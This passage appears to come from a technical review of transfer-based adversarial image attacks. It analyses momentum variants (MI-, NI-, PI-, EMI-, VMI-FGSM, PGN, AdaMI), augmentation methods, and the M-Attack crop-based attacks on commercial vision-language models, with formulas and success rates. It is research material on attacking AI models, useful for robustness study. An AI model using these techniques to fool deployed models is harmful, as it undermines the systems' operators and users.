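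Whether NI-FGSM improves on MI-FGSM, and by how much, depends on the models. In Wang and He's twelve pairings of ordinary classifiers, NI-FGSM did better in eleven, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Against models trained to resist adversarial examples, it did slightly worse in nine of twelve. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, also found no benefit against such models. When they built images on four classifiers at once, the average success rate was 39.5% for MI-FGSM and 37.1% for NI-FGSM. Tao and colleagues, who used ResNet-34 as the surrogate and half the usual budget, measured gains of only 0.3 to 1.5 points on seven ordinary victim models. NI-FGSM computes no extra gradients, so any gain has to come from better use of past ones.

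### Sampling along the previous gradient

The momentum buffer may not be the best direction for the look-ahead. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* with PI-FGSM, a variant that looks ahead along only the previous step's gradient, $d_{t-1}$. It computes the new gradient at $x_t + \alpha d_{t-1}$. The buffer still accumulates every gradient and sets the direction in which the image moves.

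Their main attack, the enhanced momentum method EMI-FGSM, takes gradients at $N$ points along a similar line and averages them:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + c_i\,\bar d_{t-1},\, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\bar d_t}{\|\bar d_t\|_1}$$

They used 11 points, with coefficients $c_i$ evenly spaced from −7 to 7. On the first step there is no previous gradient, so all 11 points are the same as the original image and the extra gradients add nothing. The next table gives their transfer success rates for images built on Inception v3 with ε = 16.

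| Attack | Where it takes the gradient | Gradients per step | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Current image | 1 | 44.5% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| NI-FGSM | Ahead along the buffer | 1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| PI-FGSM | Ahead along the previous gradient | 1 | 60.2% | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 points along the previous average gradient | 11 | 72.7% | 69.9% | 59.5% |

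PI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 13 to 17 points with the same number of gradients, the clearest gain among these attacks from past gradients alone. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead over NI-FGSM to NI-FGSM's momentum buffer, which holds too much old information to describe the loss near the current image. The two attacks' jumps may also differ in length. If the code divides by the mean, NI-FGSM's jump grows from step to step, while PI-FGSM's depends on only one gradient. A test with jumps of equal length would be needed to show that direction explains the lead.

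A little over half of EMI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM is already present in PI-FGSM. It would be wrong, though, to read the rest simply as the value of ten more gradients, because the two attacks do different things. For a smooth loss with second-derivative matrix $H$, the gradient at a point displaced by $d$ is approximately

$$\nabla_x J(x + d) \approx \nabla_x J(x) + Hd$$

A look-ahead adds the term $Hd$ to the gradient, which anticipates how the gradient will change. EMI-FGSM averages gradients at points along a line, half of them behind the current image. The coefficients that place these points sum to zero, so the $Hd$ terms cancel in the average. EMI-FGSM therefore smooths the gradient along the line rather than looking ahead.

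The extra gradients in EMI-FGSM improve transfer. With $N = 1$, the method reduces to MI-FGSM, and transfer success rose quickly as Wang and colleagues increased $N$ to 11, then only slightly. Success also depended on the distance between the points. It rose as the range of coefficients widened from ±1 to ±3, stayed about level from ±4 to ±7 and fell a little beyond that. The printed formula does not normalise $\bar d_{t-1}$, so these coefficients cannot be converted directly into pixel levels.

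They also compared directions while still averaging over several points. Points along the buffer gave considerably lower success than points along the previous gradient. Random points around the image were worse on ordinary classifiers but slightly better on models trained to resist attacks. This last comparison favours EMI-FGSM somewhat, because the random points lay within α (1.6 levels) of the image, and random points in other experiments, described below, worked best at much greater distances.

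The reported average gain of 11.1 points over NI-FGSM understates the effect on transfer because one of the seven models included is the surrogate, on which both attacks always succeed. Across the six victim models, the average gain is 12.9 points.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He also use gradients from around the attack's path, but their attack, VMI-FGSM, applies them one step late. At each step it computes the gradient at the current image and at $N$ noisy copies of it. The difference between the copies' average gradient and the image's own gradient becomes a correction for the next step:

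$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x_{t-1} + r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}, y)$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t\|_1}$$

The correction starts at zero. They set $N$ to 20 and drew each entry of the noise $r_i$ uniformly from −1.5ε to 1.5ε, which is up to 24 pixel levels in either direction when ε is 16. The vector $v_t$, which they call the gradient variance, measures how the gradient at one point differs from the average around it. Its entries can be positive or negative, so it is not a variance in the statistical sense.

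The idea comes from methods that speed up training, such as stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG). Training normally estimates each gradient from a few examples. SVRG occasionally computes the gradient over the whole training set and uses it to correct the estimates in between, so one full computation serves many steps. VMI-FGSM uses the same form of correction but recomputes it at every step. Each step takes 21 gradients, so a ten-step attack takes 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The last 20 do not affect the image, because they only prepare a correction for an eleventh step, which the attack does not take.

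A short calculation shows what the correction does to the buffer. Let $\bar G(x_i)$ be the average gradient over the noisy copies of $x_i$. If μ = 1, and leaving out the division by the L1 norm, each correction cancels the raw gradient from the step before:

$$g_{t+1} \approx \nabla_x J(x_t, y) + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\bar G(x_i)$$

The older raw gradients cancel, so the buffer contains only the newest one, and everything older is an average over 20 noisy copies. VMI-FGSM is therefore close to MI-FGSM with averaged gradients and a one-step delay. The real attack normalises each term, and because the lengths vary from step to step, the raw gradients don't cancel completely. Even so, this suggests that most of VMI-FGSM's advantage comes from computing more gradients rather than from a better way of accumulating them.

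Averaging over noisy copies amounts to taking the gradient of a blurred loss, which removes peaks and dips much narrower than the noise. If those narrow features belong to the surrogate alone, removing them should help transfer. The size of the gains fits this explanation. For attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, VMI-FGSM raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7%, and its gains across all twelve pairings of ordinary classifiers ranged from 17 to 28 points. Wang and He found that noise of only ε/5 already helped a great deal. Success on ordinary classifiers peaked at 1.5ε, while success on models trained to resist attacks was still rising at that noise level. Using more than 20 copies added little.

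Where the gradients are taken also seems to matter, not just how many there are. EMI-FGSM gained 28.2 points on Inception v4 with 11 gradients per step, and VMI-FGSM gained 28.1 with 21. The images differed, but the settings were otherwise much the same. Looking ahead also still helped after averaging. When Wang and He added NI-FGSM's jump to VMI-FGSM, which needs no extra gradients, success on the ordinary victims rose by another 2 to 7 points.

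Variance tuning helps less when the attacker already averages in other ways. When the attacks with and without it both used resized, shifted and rescaled copies of the image, its benefit on Inception v4 fell from 28.1 percentage points to 3.2. Part of the drop is a ceiling effect, since the attack without variance tuning already succeeded 85.4% of the time. Variance tuning still added 14 to 20 points against three models with defensive training, where success rates had more room to rise.

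### Penalising the gradient's size

VMI-FGSM blurs the loss, whereas PGN, which stands for penalising gradient norm, looks for places where it is already flat. Ge and colleagues built it in 2023 on the flatness penalty described earlier. At a random neighbour $z$ of the current image, the attack tries to increase

$$J(z, y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_z J(z, y)\|_2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a network with hundreds of thousands of inputs. PGN approximates them by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Let $u$ be the gradient at $z$ divided by its length and $h$ a small distance. The gradient of the whole expression is then approximately

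$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla J(z) + \rho\,\nabla J(z - hu), \qquad \rho = \lambda/h$$

This is a mixture of the gradient at the neighbour and the gradient a short step away in the direction of lower loss. The two gradients are nearly equal where the loss is flat, so the penalty has little effect there. Where the loss is steeply curved they differ, and the mixture favours a direction common to both. The attack averages these mixtures over several neighbours and adds the result to the ordinary momentum buffer. Each neighbour requires two gradients, so a step with $N$ neighbours requires $2N$.

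PGN transfers to other models better than MI-FGSM does. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the success rate from 36.8% to 59.5% on Inception v3 and from 25.9% to 44.8% on the vision transformer Swin-T. This comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra gradients. Ge and colleagues' earlier test of the penalty is more direct evidence that flatness helps, but estimating the penalty also takes additional gradients. Such methods can take much longer to run. NCS, a later attack that also samples around the image, took 288 seconds in Tao and colleagues' timing test, compared with 21 for MI-FGSM.

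These attacks also change the image more within the same budget. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the original images was 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 31.6 for NI-FGSM, 40.5 for VMI-FGSM, 43.4 for EMI-FGSM and 56.4 for PGN. One plausible reason is that averaged gradients change sign less often between steps, so fewer pixels move back towards their original values. The attacks' success rates on Inception v3 follow nearly the same order as their distances. Chen and colleagues found that perturbation size accounts for a good part of momentum's own advantage, and it may also account for some of these gains. It cannot account for all of them, since RAP, a 2022 attack, had a distance of 68.0, larger than PGN's, but a lower success rate (50.3%).

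### Replacing the sign function

All the attacks above still follow only the sign of the buffer. Tao and colleagues point out that the sign function is itself a kind of adaptive step. For any non-zero entry $g_i$ of a gradient,

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2}}$$

On this view, a sign update is an adaptive method like Adam, except that its scaling depends only on the current step. The obvious change is to make the scaling depend on earlier steps too, which requires no extra gradient computations.

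Yin and colleagues had tried this in 2020 with AI-FGM, an attack modelled on Adam. It feeds L1-normalised gradients into Adam's two moving averages, $m$ and $v$, and updates the image by

$$s_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \delta}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha_t\,\frac{s_t}{\|s_t\|_2}\Big\}$$

The attack fixes the L2 length of each step and clips any pixel that goes over the budget. Taking the sign of $s_t$ instead would move the attack in the same direction as MI-FGSM, because the denominator of $s_t$ is always positive and so never changes the sign of $m_t$.

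AI-FGM did better than MI-FGSM in all twelve pairings of ordinary classifiers, but by only 1 to 6 points. For attacks made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, the success rate rose from 54.3% to 60.7%. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the adaptive scaling, because with the chosen decay factors, β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the steps also shrink during the attack. The root mean square change per pixel falls from about 3.1 levels on the first step to 1.0 on the last, while in MI-FGSM it stays at 1.6. If gradients near the original image transfer better, long early steps may help by themselves. Yin and colleagues also chose the decay factors by testing combinations on Inception v4 and one defended model, both of which are among the victims in their main results.

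With β₁ = 0.99, the memory of past gradients differs little from MI-FGSM's. After ten steps, the oldest gradient still has 91% of the newest one's weight, while MI-FGSM with μ = 1 weights them all equally.

Tao and colleagues proposed a different memory for the scaling in December 2025. Their attack, AdaMI, builds the momentum buffer $g$ exactly as MI-FGSM does, but averages the squares of the buffer where Adam averages the squares of the gradients:

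$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\Big)$$

All the operations apply to each pixel value separately, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget. Together, the scaling factors are called a momentum-based adaptive matrix. With β = 0 and a constant α, the formula reduces to MI-FGSM, apart from the tiny constant δ. With a larger β, a pixel moves by less than α if its buffer entry has shrunk since earlier steps.

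Their main argument for the change is that it improves convergence. A sign update with a fixed α cannot settle on a maximum that lies between two steps, because the pixel keeps jumping across it. AdaMI shrinks its steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. Tao and colleagues prove that the loss at the average of the images it passes through approaches the maximum within the budget, provided the loss is concave there.

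The proof applies only loosely to real attacks. It assumes a concave function, which cannot have separate local maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found many of them within the budget. The guarantee also concerns the average image over a long run, while the attack returns the last image after ten steps. Tao and colleagues observed that AdaMI increased the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM, but they acknowledge that transfer depends on many other factors and that AdaMI's improvement is sometimes marginal.

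The measured gains are small. With images built on ResNet-34, AdaMI improved on MI-FGSM by 1.0 to 4.3 points across seven ordinary victim models, while the running time rose by about 3 seconds and the Fréchet Inception Distance by 4.3. AdaMI also lacks Adam's correction for starting $v$ at zero, so its first step is $1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$ times α, or 3.2 times α if β is 0.9. Like AI-FGM, AdaMI therefore changes the step length as well as the scaling.

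The same study also tested a closer relative of AI-FGM, which scales the momentum buffer by the average of the squared raw gradients, as Adam does. It beat MI-FGSM on only three of seven victims, by at most 2.5 points, and raised the distance to 37.3. This casts some doubt on the earlier result, since Adam-style scaling does not seem reliably better than the sign function, at least in this setting.

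Adaptive scaling adds least to the attacks that already average many gradients. When Tao and colleagues added it to VMI-FGSM and PGN, success rates on the seven ordinary victim models rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

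## What does momentum do when each gradient comes from a different random augmentation?

VMI-FGSM and PGN average gradients from random points near the image. Other attacks resize, shift or darken the image before taking the gradient, and most of them also use a momentum buffer. If these changes are random, the buffer mixes gradients from different versions of the image as well as from different steps.

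### Three augmentations

The diverse input method (DIM) came first, in 2018. At each step, with probability 0.5, Xie and colleagues enlarge the image from 299 pixels on a side to a random size below 330, then pad it with zeros to 330 by 330 at a random position. They then compute one gradient and use it as usual. They borrowed the idea from data augmentation, which reduces overfitting by training a model on altered copies of its training images.

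They ran DIM with and without momentum (μ = 1) on 5,000 images. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, momentum raised DIM's success rate from 35.5% to 63.9%. The next table gives averages over the three other ordinary classifiers and momentum's gain in percentage points.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Gain | DIM without momentum | DIM with momentum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
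| Inception v3 | 11.8% | 32.9% | 21 | 28.2% | 57.1% | 29 |
| Inception v4 | 15.4% | 41.4% | 26 | 31.8% | 62.2% | 30 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 17.5% | 45.7% | 28 | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27 |
| ResNet-152 | 17.6% | 45.5% | 28 | 49.2% | 76.7% | 28 |

Momentum added an average of 25.8 points to I-FGSM, which uses no augmentation, and 28.4 points when the attack used augmentation, so most of its benefit in DIM seems to have little to do with averaging over augmentations. Against three models with defensive training, augmentation raised momentum's average gain from 7.5 to 11.9 points. But when Xie and colleagues attacked six models at once and tested on a seventh, augmentation reduced momentum's gain on the ordinary classifiers from about 30 points to 15. Some of that drop may be a ceiling effect, but the benefits of momentum and augmentation may also partly overlap.

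The translation-invariant method, TIM, handles shifts without any random draws. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, set out to maximise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ and $j$ pixels. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, computing the sum exactly would take 225 gradients per step. They assume instead that the model has nearly the same gradient at a slightly shifted image as at the original. The sum then reduces to averaging shifted copies of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring it with a 15 by 15 kernel. They support this assumption by showing that the loss changes smoothly under shifts of up to ten pixels, but similar losses do not guarantee similar gradients.

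With images built on Inception v3, TIM's blurring raised average success against eight defences from 14% to 30% for MI-FGSM and from 12% to 25% for one-step FGSM. The experiment did not include I-FGSM, so it does not show how much momentum itself adds to TIM.

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced both NI-FGSM and the scale-invariant method, SIM. "Scale" here means brightness. SIM divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, takes a gradient for each copy and adds the average to the buffer. On Inception v4, this raised NI-FGSM's success rate from 52.6% to 76.0%, using five times as many gradients. Lin and colleagues justify the method by showing that a classifier's average loss stays almost constant when they multiply the pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The darkest copy, at one sixteenth, falls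 outside that range.

"Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks" treats augmentation as a way to get more models without training another one. If a transformation $T$ leaves the loss nearly unchanged, then $f(T(x))$ behaves like a second model, and attacking many such copies resembles attacking an ensemble. SIM attacks all five scaled copies of the image at every step, whereas DIM attacks one random copy per step and so combines copies only through the momentum buffer and the image itself.

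In another early example, Milton (2018), in *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method*, combined momentum with random crops, blurring and rotation in an entry that placed 14th of 132 teams in a face-recognition contest. He did not compare results with and without momentum.

### One gradient as a noisy sample

An attacker who uses random augmentation would ideally follow the average gradient over all possible augmentations. Averaging over many draws at every step takes a lot of computation, and Xie and colleagues deliberately left it out of DIM. Each step of DIM instead uses a single gradient, sampled from the distribution whose average they want.

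Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$. It has two parts:

$$g_t = G(x_t) + \xi_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_t] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\xi_t\|^2 = \sigma^2$$

The shared part $G(x_t)$ is the average gradient over all augmentations of the current image. The remainder $\xi_t$ is specific to one crop, shift or resize. It averages zero by definition, and its variance σ² measures how much the gradient depends on which augmentation is drawn. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) uses this model for random crops in M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models, and describes momentum as replaying old crop gradients.

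In gradient replay, the momentum buffer reuses gradients computed earlier on other random augmentations. MI-FGSM without augmentation also reuses old gradients, but it computes them all on the full image, so there is no augmentation noise to remove.

### How much noise replay removes

Suppose the attacker takes $K$ fresh crops of the current image and averages their gradients. The shared part stays the same, while independent errors partly cancel:

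$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound whose second term accounts for correlated errors. That term isn't needed when the attacker draws the crops independently, because the errors are then uncorrelated on average.

A momentum buffer averages across steps instead. For the moving average $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$, a gradient from $i$ steps ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^i$. If σ² stays constant, the noise left in a buffer that has been running for a long time is

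$$\sigma^2 (1-\beta)^2 \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2i} = \sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

With β = 0.9 this is σ²/19, so each step's direction has as little crop noise as an average over 19 fresh crops, even though the attacker computes only one gradient per step.

The same formula appears in recent work on Muon, an optimiser that trains neural networks by updating whole weight matrices. There the noise comes from the random batch of training examples at each step, and *Phases of Muon* (2026) describes momentum as enlarging the batch by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) adds a correction for short runs. After $n$ gradients, a buffer with Adam's correction for starting at zero is worth

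$$K_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{1-\beta^n}{1+\beta^n}$$

fresh crops. For β = 0.9 this is only 9.2 after ten steps and 14.9 after twenty. The figure of 19 applies to long attacks such as M-Attack-V2, which takes 300 steps, and not to the ten-step attacks common on image classifiers.

Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.2 between gradients from successive steps in M-Attack-V2, even though each gradient was already an average over ten crops. If the two gradients consist of a shared part plus independent noise, the noise has four times the squared length of the shared part. A single gradient would then have a cosine of 0.45 with the shared part, which is the direction the attacker wants. Replay with β = 0.9 would raise that to 0.91, provided the shared part stayed the same throughout.

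### The price is staleness

The shared part does not stay the same, because the image changes at every step. The buffer contains $G(x_{t-1})$, $G(x_{t-2})$ and so on, each from an earlier image. The average age of its gradients, weighted by their share of the buffer, is

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} i\,\beta^i = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

or 9 steps for β = 0.9. This is directly linked to the benefit, since $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ equals one plus twice the average age. A buffer worth more crops must therefore contain older gradients.

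The plain sum with μ = 1 follows the same rule. It weights all $n$ gradients equally, so the effective number of crops is $n$ and the average age of the gradients is $(n-1)/2$.

| Buffer | Steps so far | Worth in fresh crops | Average age in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, β = 0.5 | many | 3 | 1 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9 | many | 19 | 9 |
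| Moving average, β = 0.99 | many | 199 | 99 |
| Plain sum, μ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Plain sum, μ = 1 | 300 | 300 | 149.5 |

In a ten-step attack, a plain sum of the gradients and a moving average with β = 0.9 are almost interchangeable. Over 300 steps they are very different, because the sum weights every gradient equally, so half its weight comes from the first 150 steps.

The harm from an old gradient depends on how far the image has moved since and how quickly the gradient changes along the way. If each step has length at most η, and $G$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error from staleness is at most $L\eta\beta/(1-\beta)$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that old gradients are "partially stale" but argue that they remain informative because the steps are small. Their step size is 1.275 levels, so nine steps in one direction would move a pixel by 11.5 levels out of a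 budget of 16, which is not obviously small. Pixels that change direction, or have already reached the limit, move less.

*A Note on the Convergence of Muon* (2025) puts noise and staleness into one bound on the error of the buffer:

$$\text{error} \le \sigma\beta^t + \sigma\sqrt{1-\beta} + \frac{\eta L}{1-\beta}$$

The first term comes from the start of the run and soon fades. The second is noise, which shrinks as β approaches 1, and the third is staleness, which grows. The sum of the last two is smallest when

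$$1-\beta = \Big(\frac{2\eta L}{\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}$$

so noisier gradients and smaller steps both favour a longer memory. If the noise became eight times as large, for example, the best memory would be four times as long.

Xie and colleagues varied DIM's step size α and set the number of steps to ε/α, so that smaller steps covered the same total distance. Transfer improved with smaller steps when the attack used momentum and hardly changed when it didn't. Replay would produce this pattern, because with μ = 1 and smaller steps, the buffer contains more augmentations and so less noise, while the average gradient still lags by about half the path. When they instead kept the step size at 1 and raised the number of steps from 15 to 31, the gap between the attacks with and without momentum narrowed. They did not repeat either sweep without augmentation, so the results don't show whether the noise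 contributed to these patterns.

Without augmentation, σ is zero and the bound is smallest at β = 0, which means no momentum, yet MI-FGSM transfers best with μ near 1. The direction closest to the surrogate's current gradient is evidently not the one that transfers best. Some of the earlier experiments suggest that gradients measured near the original image are especially useful for transfer, so staleness may be partly a benefit. Averaging over an unlimited number of crops would remove the crop noise, but the result would still be the average gradient of one surrogate, which may differ from the victim's.

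### From single steps to the finished image

The figure of 19 crops applies only to a single step. An attack that took 19 fresh crops at each of 300 steps would compute 5,700 gradients, while replay reuses the same 300, so successive buffers share many errors.

If each step added the buffer to the image, replay would remove hardly any noise from the final perturbation. Each gradient would enter with weight $1-\beta$, then with $(1-\beta)\beta$ at the next step, and so on, and these weights add up to 1. Without momentum, each gradient would enter once with weight 1. Except for the last few gradients, momentum would therefore change only when each gradient is added, not its total weight.

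This may help explain a disagreement in the literature on training. *Momentum Does Not Reduce Stochastic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that momentum reduces noise in neither the gradients nor the search direction. It estimates noise through a formula for the best batch size, not from the variance of the buffer, so it does not contradict the calculation above. A single buffer can be much less noisy than a single gradient even if the whole run is no less noisy.

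Most transfer attacks take the sign of the buffer, and this changes the result. Suppose a pixel's crop noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation five times the size of the shared gradient. A single gradient has the right sign 58% of the time, so without momentum the pixel moves an average of 0.16 step sizes in the right direction per iteration. A buffer with β = 0.9 has the right sign 81% of the time, which raises the average to 0.62 step sizes, nearly four times as far.

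Pixels with no shared gradient also move further. Their buffer entries are pure noise, but each entry tends to keep its sign from one step to the next. Over a long run, and ignoring the perturbation budget, such a pixel typically ends up about 3.6 times as far from its original value as it would without replay. For pixels with weak gradients, replay has much the same effect as a larger step size. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations account for a good part of momentum's advantage. A fair test of replay would compare attacks with perturbations of the same size.

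Some evidence from model training suggests that averaging gradients before discarding their magnitudes has a benefit of its own. In *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, which sets all the singular values of a matrix to 1, much as the sign function sets all magnitudes to 1. Two language models trained better when momentum was applied before this operation than when it was applied afterward or not at all. They explain that the operation makes weak, noisy directions as large as strong ones, and later averaging cannot fully undo this. MI-FGSM also applies momentum before the sign function. It divides each gradient by its L1 norm before averaging, but this preserves the relative sizes of the pixels' entries. How far the result carries over from weight matrices to adversarial images is an open question.

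### Why steady directions are weak evidence

Successive updates in MI-FGSM point in similar directions, but the momentum buffer would cause this even if the gradients were pure noise. A short calculation shows how similar the updates would be in that case.

Suppose every gradient is independent noise of the same average length. For the moving average, the new buffer is β times the old one plus a small amount of fresh noise, and in an image with many thousands of pixel values the cosine similarity between the two is very close to β. With β = 0.9, successive buffers have a similarity of 0.9. For the plain sum after $t$ and $t+1$ gradients, the similarity is

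$$\frac{t\sigma^2}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{(t+1)\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}}$$

which is about 0.95 at $t = 9$. Taking signs lowers it somewhat. For Gaussian noise a correlation of $r$ becomes $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so 0.95 becomes about 0.8.

The same reasoning accounts for a result from Wang and colleagues. With an empty buffer at the start of the attack, they found that the similarity between the directions at the first and third steps was nearly 0.3 lower than between those at the eighth and tenth. If the gradients were pure noise added in a plain sum, the similarities would be $\sqrt{1/3} = 0.58$ and $\sqrt{8/10} = 0.89$, a difference of 0.32. When they first filled the buffer with five preliminary gradients, the measured difference was less than 0.1, and the predicted difference is 0.06. Filling the buffer did improve transfer, but these similarities are not evidence that steadier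 directions were the cause.

Similarity between raw gradients is more informative than similarity between buffers, because raw gradients from different steps have no terms in common. The figure of 0.2 for M-Attack-V2 appears to compare raw gradients, since successive buffers with β = 0.9 would have a similarity of at least 0.9. To measure what replay achieves, one could compare the buffer with the average gradient over several hundred fresh crops of the current image. Noise and staleness in the buffer would both lower that similarity, and the overlap between successive buffers would not inflate it.

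### Pixels outside the crop, and a misleading name

Unlike DIM's resizing, random cropping leaves some pixels out of the surrogate's input, so their gradients are exactly zero. Without momentum, the attack doesn't change those pixels until a later crop includes them. If crops include a given pixel half the time, it changes in only about 150 of 300 steps.

With momentum, a pixel outside the crop keeps moving. Its buffer entry shrinks by the decay factor at each step, or stays the same if μ = 1, but keeps its sign, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel by the full step size in its last direction until a new crop reverses it. Under an Adam-style update, the movement shrinks at each step. With the decay factors in M-Attack-V2, 0.9 for the gradient and 0.99 for its square, it falls to about 60% of its initial size after five steps outside the crop.

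Zhao and colleagues consider this wider coverage an advantage because each step affects the whole image without extra computation. It is also another way momentum makes the perturbation larger. A pixel receives no new gradient information while it is outside the crop, so if its last direction was wrong, the error grows.

A momentum buffer stores only one running number per pixel value, or two with Adam, and not the individual crops or gradients. The attack therefore cannot pick out a useful old gradient, drop a bad one or recompute any of them for the current image. This differs from experience replay in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Experience replay stores past experiences individually, draws some of them at random and computes new gradients from them with the program's current parameters. An attack could similarly store old crop positions and recompute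 their gradients, but each would take as much computation as a fresh random crop and offer no obvious advantage over one.

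## Why do overlapping crops give vision transformers such different gradients?

Gradient replay has the most noise to remove when different augmentations of an image give very different gradients. M-Attack, the 2025 attack that M-Attack-V2 builds on, is an extreme case. It computes each gradient on a random crop, and two crops that share most of their pixels often give almost orthogonal gradients.

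### How M-Attack works

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, began by examining earlier attacks that had failed on commercial vision-language models. The failed perturbations had nearly uniform values and no clear shapes, and about 20% of the models' responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues inferred that a perturbation must contain recognisable details of the target picture, and that comparing two whole images does not produce them.

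M-Attack compares parts instead. At each step it takes a random crop of the current image, covering between half and all of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. It does the same with the target picture. With $T_s$ and $T_t$ for these two operations, the attack then increases

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x')),\, f_j(T_t(x_{\mathrm{tar}}))\big)$$

where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are CLIP image encoders, all of them ViTs, with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The pixels inside the source crop then move one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, within a budget of ε = 16, and the next step draws two new crops. The attack takes 300 steps.

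Since each crop covers at least half the image, almost any two overlap. Li and colleagues wanted the shared area to keep the perturbation consistent and the rest to add new detail. Crops covering only 10% to 40% of the image had an average success rate of 40% across three victim models, compared with 66% for the standard range. Most attacks failed without source crops, while removing the target crop had "only a marginal impact".

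When the attack cropped neither image, the finished embeddings were the most similar, yet these images transferred worst. This looks like overfitting to the surrogate. It also weakens the same paper's proof sketch that matching parts can align two images with a lower loss than matching wholes, since a lower loss on the surrogates evidently need not mean better transfer.

The main version of M-Attack uses I-FGSM, which has no momentum. Li and colleagues also tried MI-FGSM and an Adam version in an appendix, with mixed results. MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0, lowered it from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5 and changed it little on GPT-4o. The 29% seems to come from a step size chosen for Claude, since I-FGSM with the usual step size gave 26%. Momentum also increased the root mean square change per pixel from about 9 levels to 12, so the test does not show whether any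 improvement came from better directions or larger perturbations.

The printed momentum update is also unusual in that it multiplies the new gradient by β rather than the old buffer, so earlier gradients never decay. If the code does the same, the buffer is an equally weighted sum of all past gradients, and giving older gradients less weight might have worked better over 300 steps.

### The measurements

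Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between M-Attack's gradients, averaged over 200 runs. In one test they held the target crop fixed and compared the gradients from two source crops drawn within the same step. They plotted the similarity against the crops' intersection over union (IoU), the area the two crops share divided by the area they cover together. The similarity fell steeply as the overlap shrank and was below 0.1 once the IoU was under 0.8. Two crops of equal size with an IoU of 0.8 share 89% of their area.

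The other test compared successive steps of a running attack, in which both crops change. The similarity stayed near zero throughout. M-Attack's crops seldom overlap enough to prevent this. If the crops are square and their areas are spread evenly over the permitted range, two of them have an average IoU of roughly 0.75.

The gradients must differ at pixels that both crops contain, because the pixels outside the overlap cannot explain such low similarity. If two crops with an IoU of 0.8 gave identical gradients wherever they overlap, and the gradients were spread evenly over each crop, the similarity would still be about 0.89.

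The gradients from overlapping crops are still related. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.003 of zero. A similarity of 0.1 is therefore far above chance, and even one that looks like zero on a graph may reflect a useful shared direction.

The size of that direction can be estimated from M-Attack-V2, whose gradients average ten crops and have a similarity of about 0.2 between steps. If single-crop gradients have a similarity of $c$ and their errors are independent, averages over $K$ crops have a similarity of

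$$\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}$$

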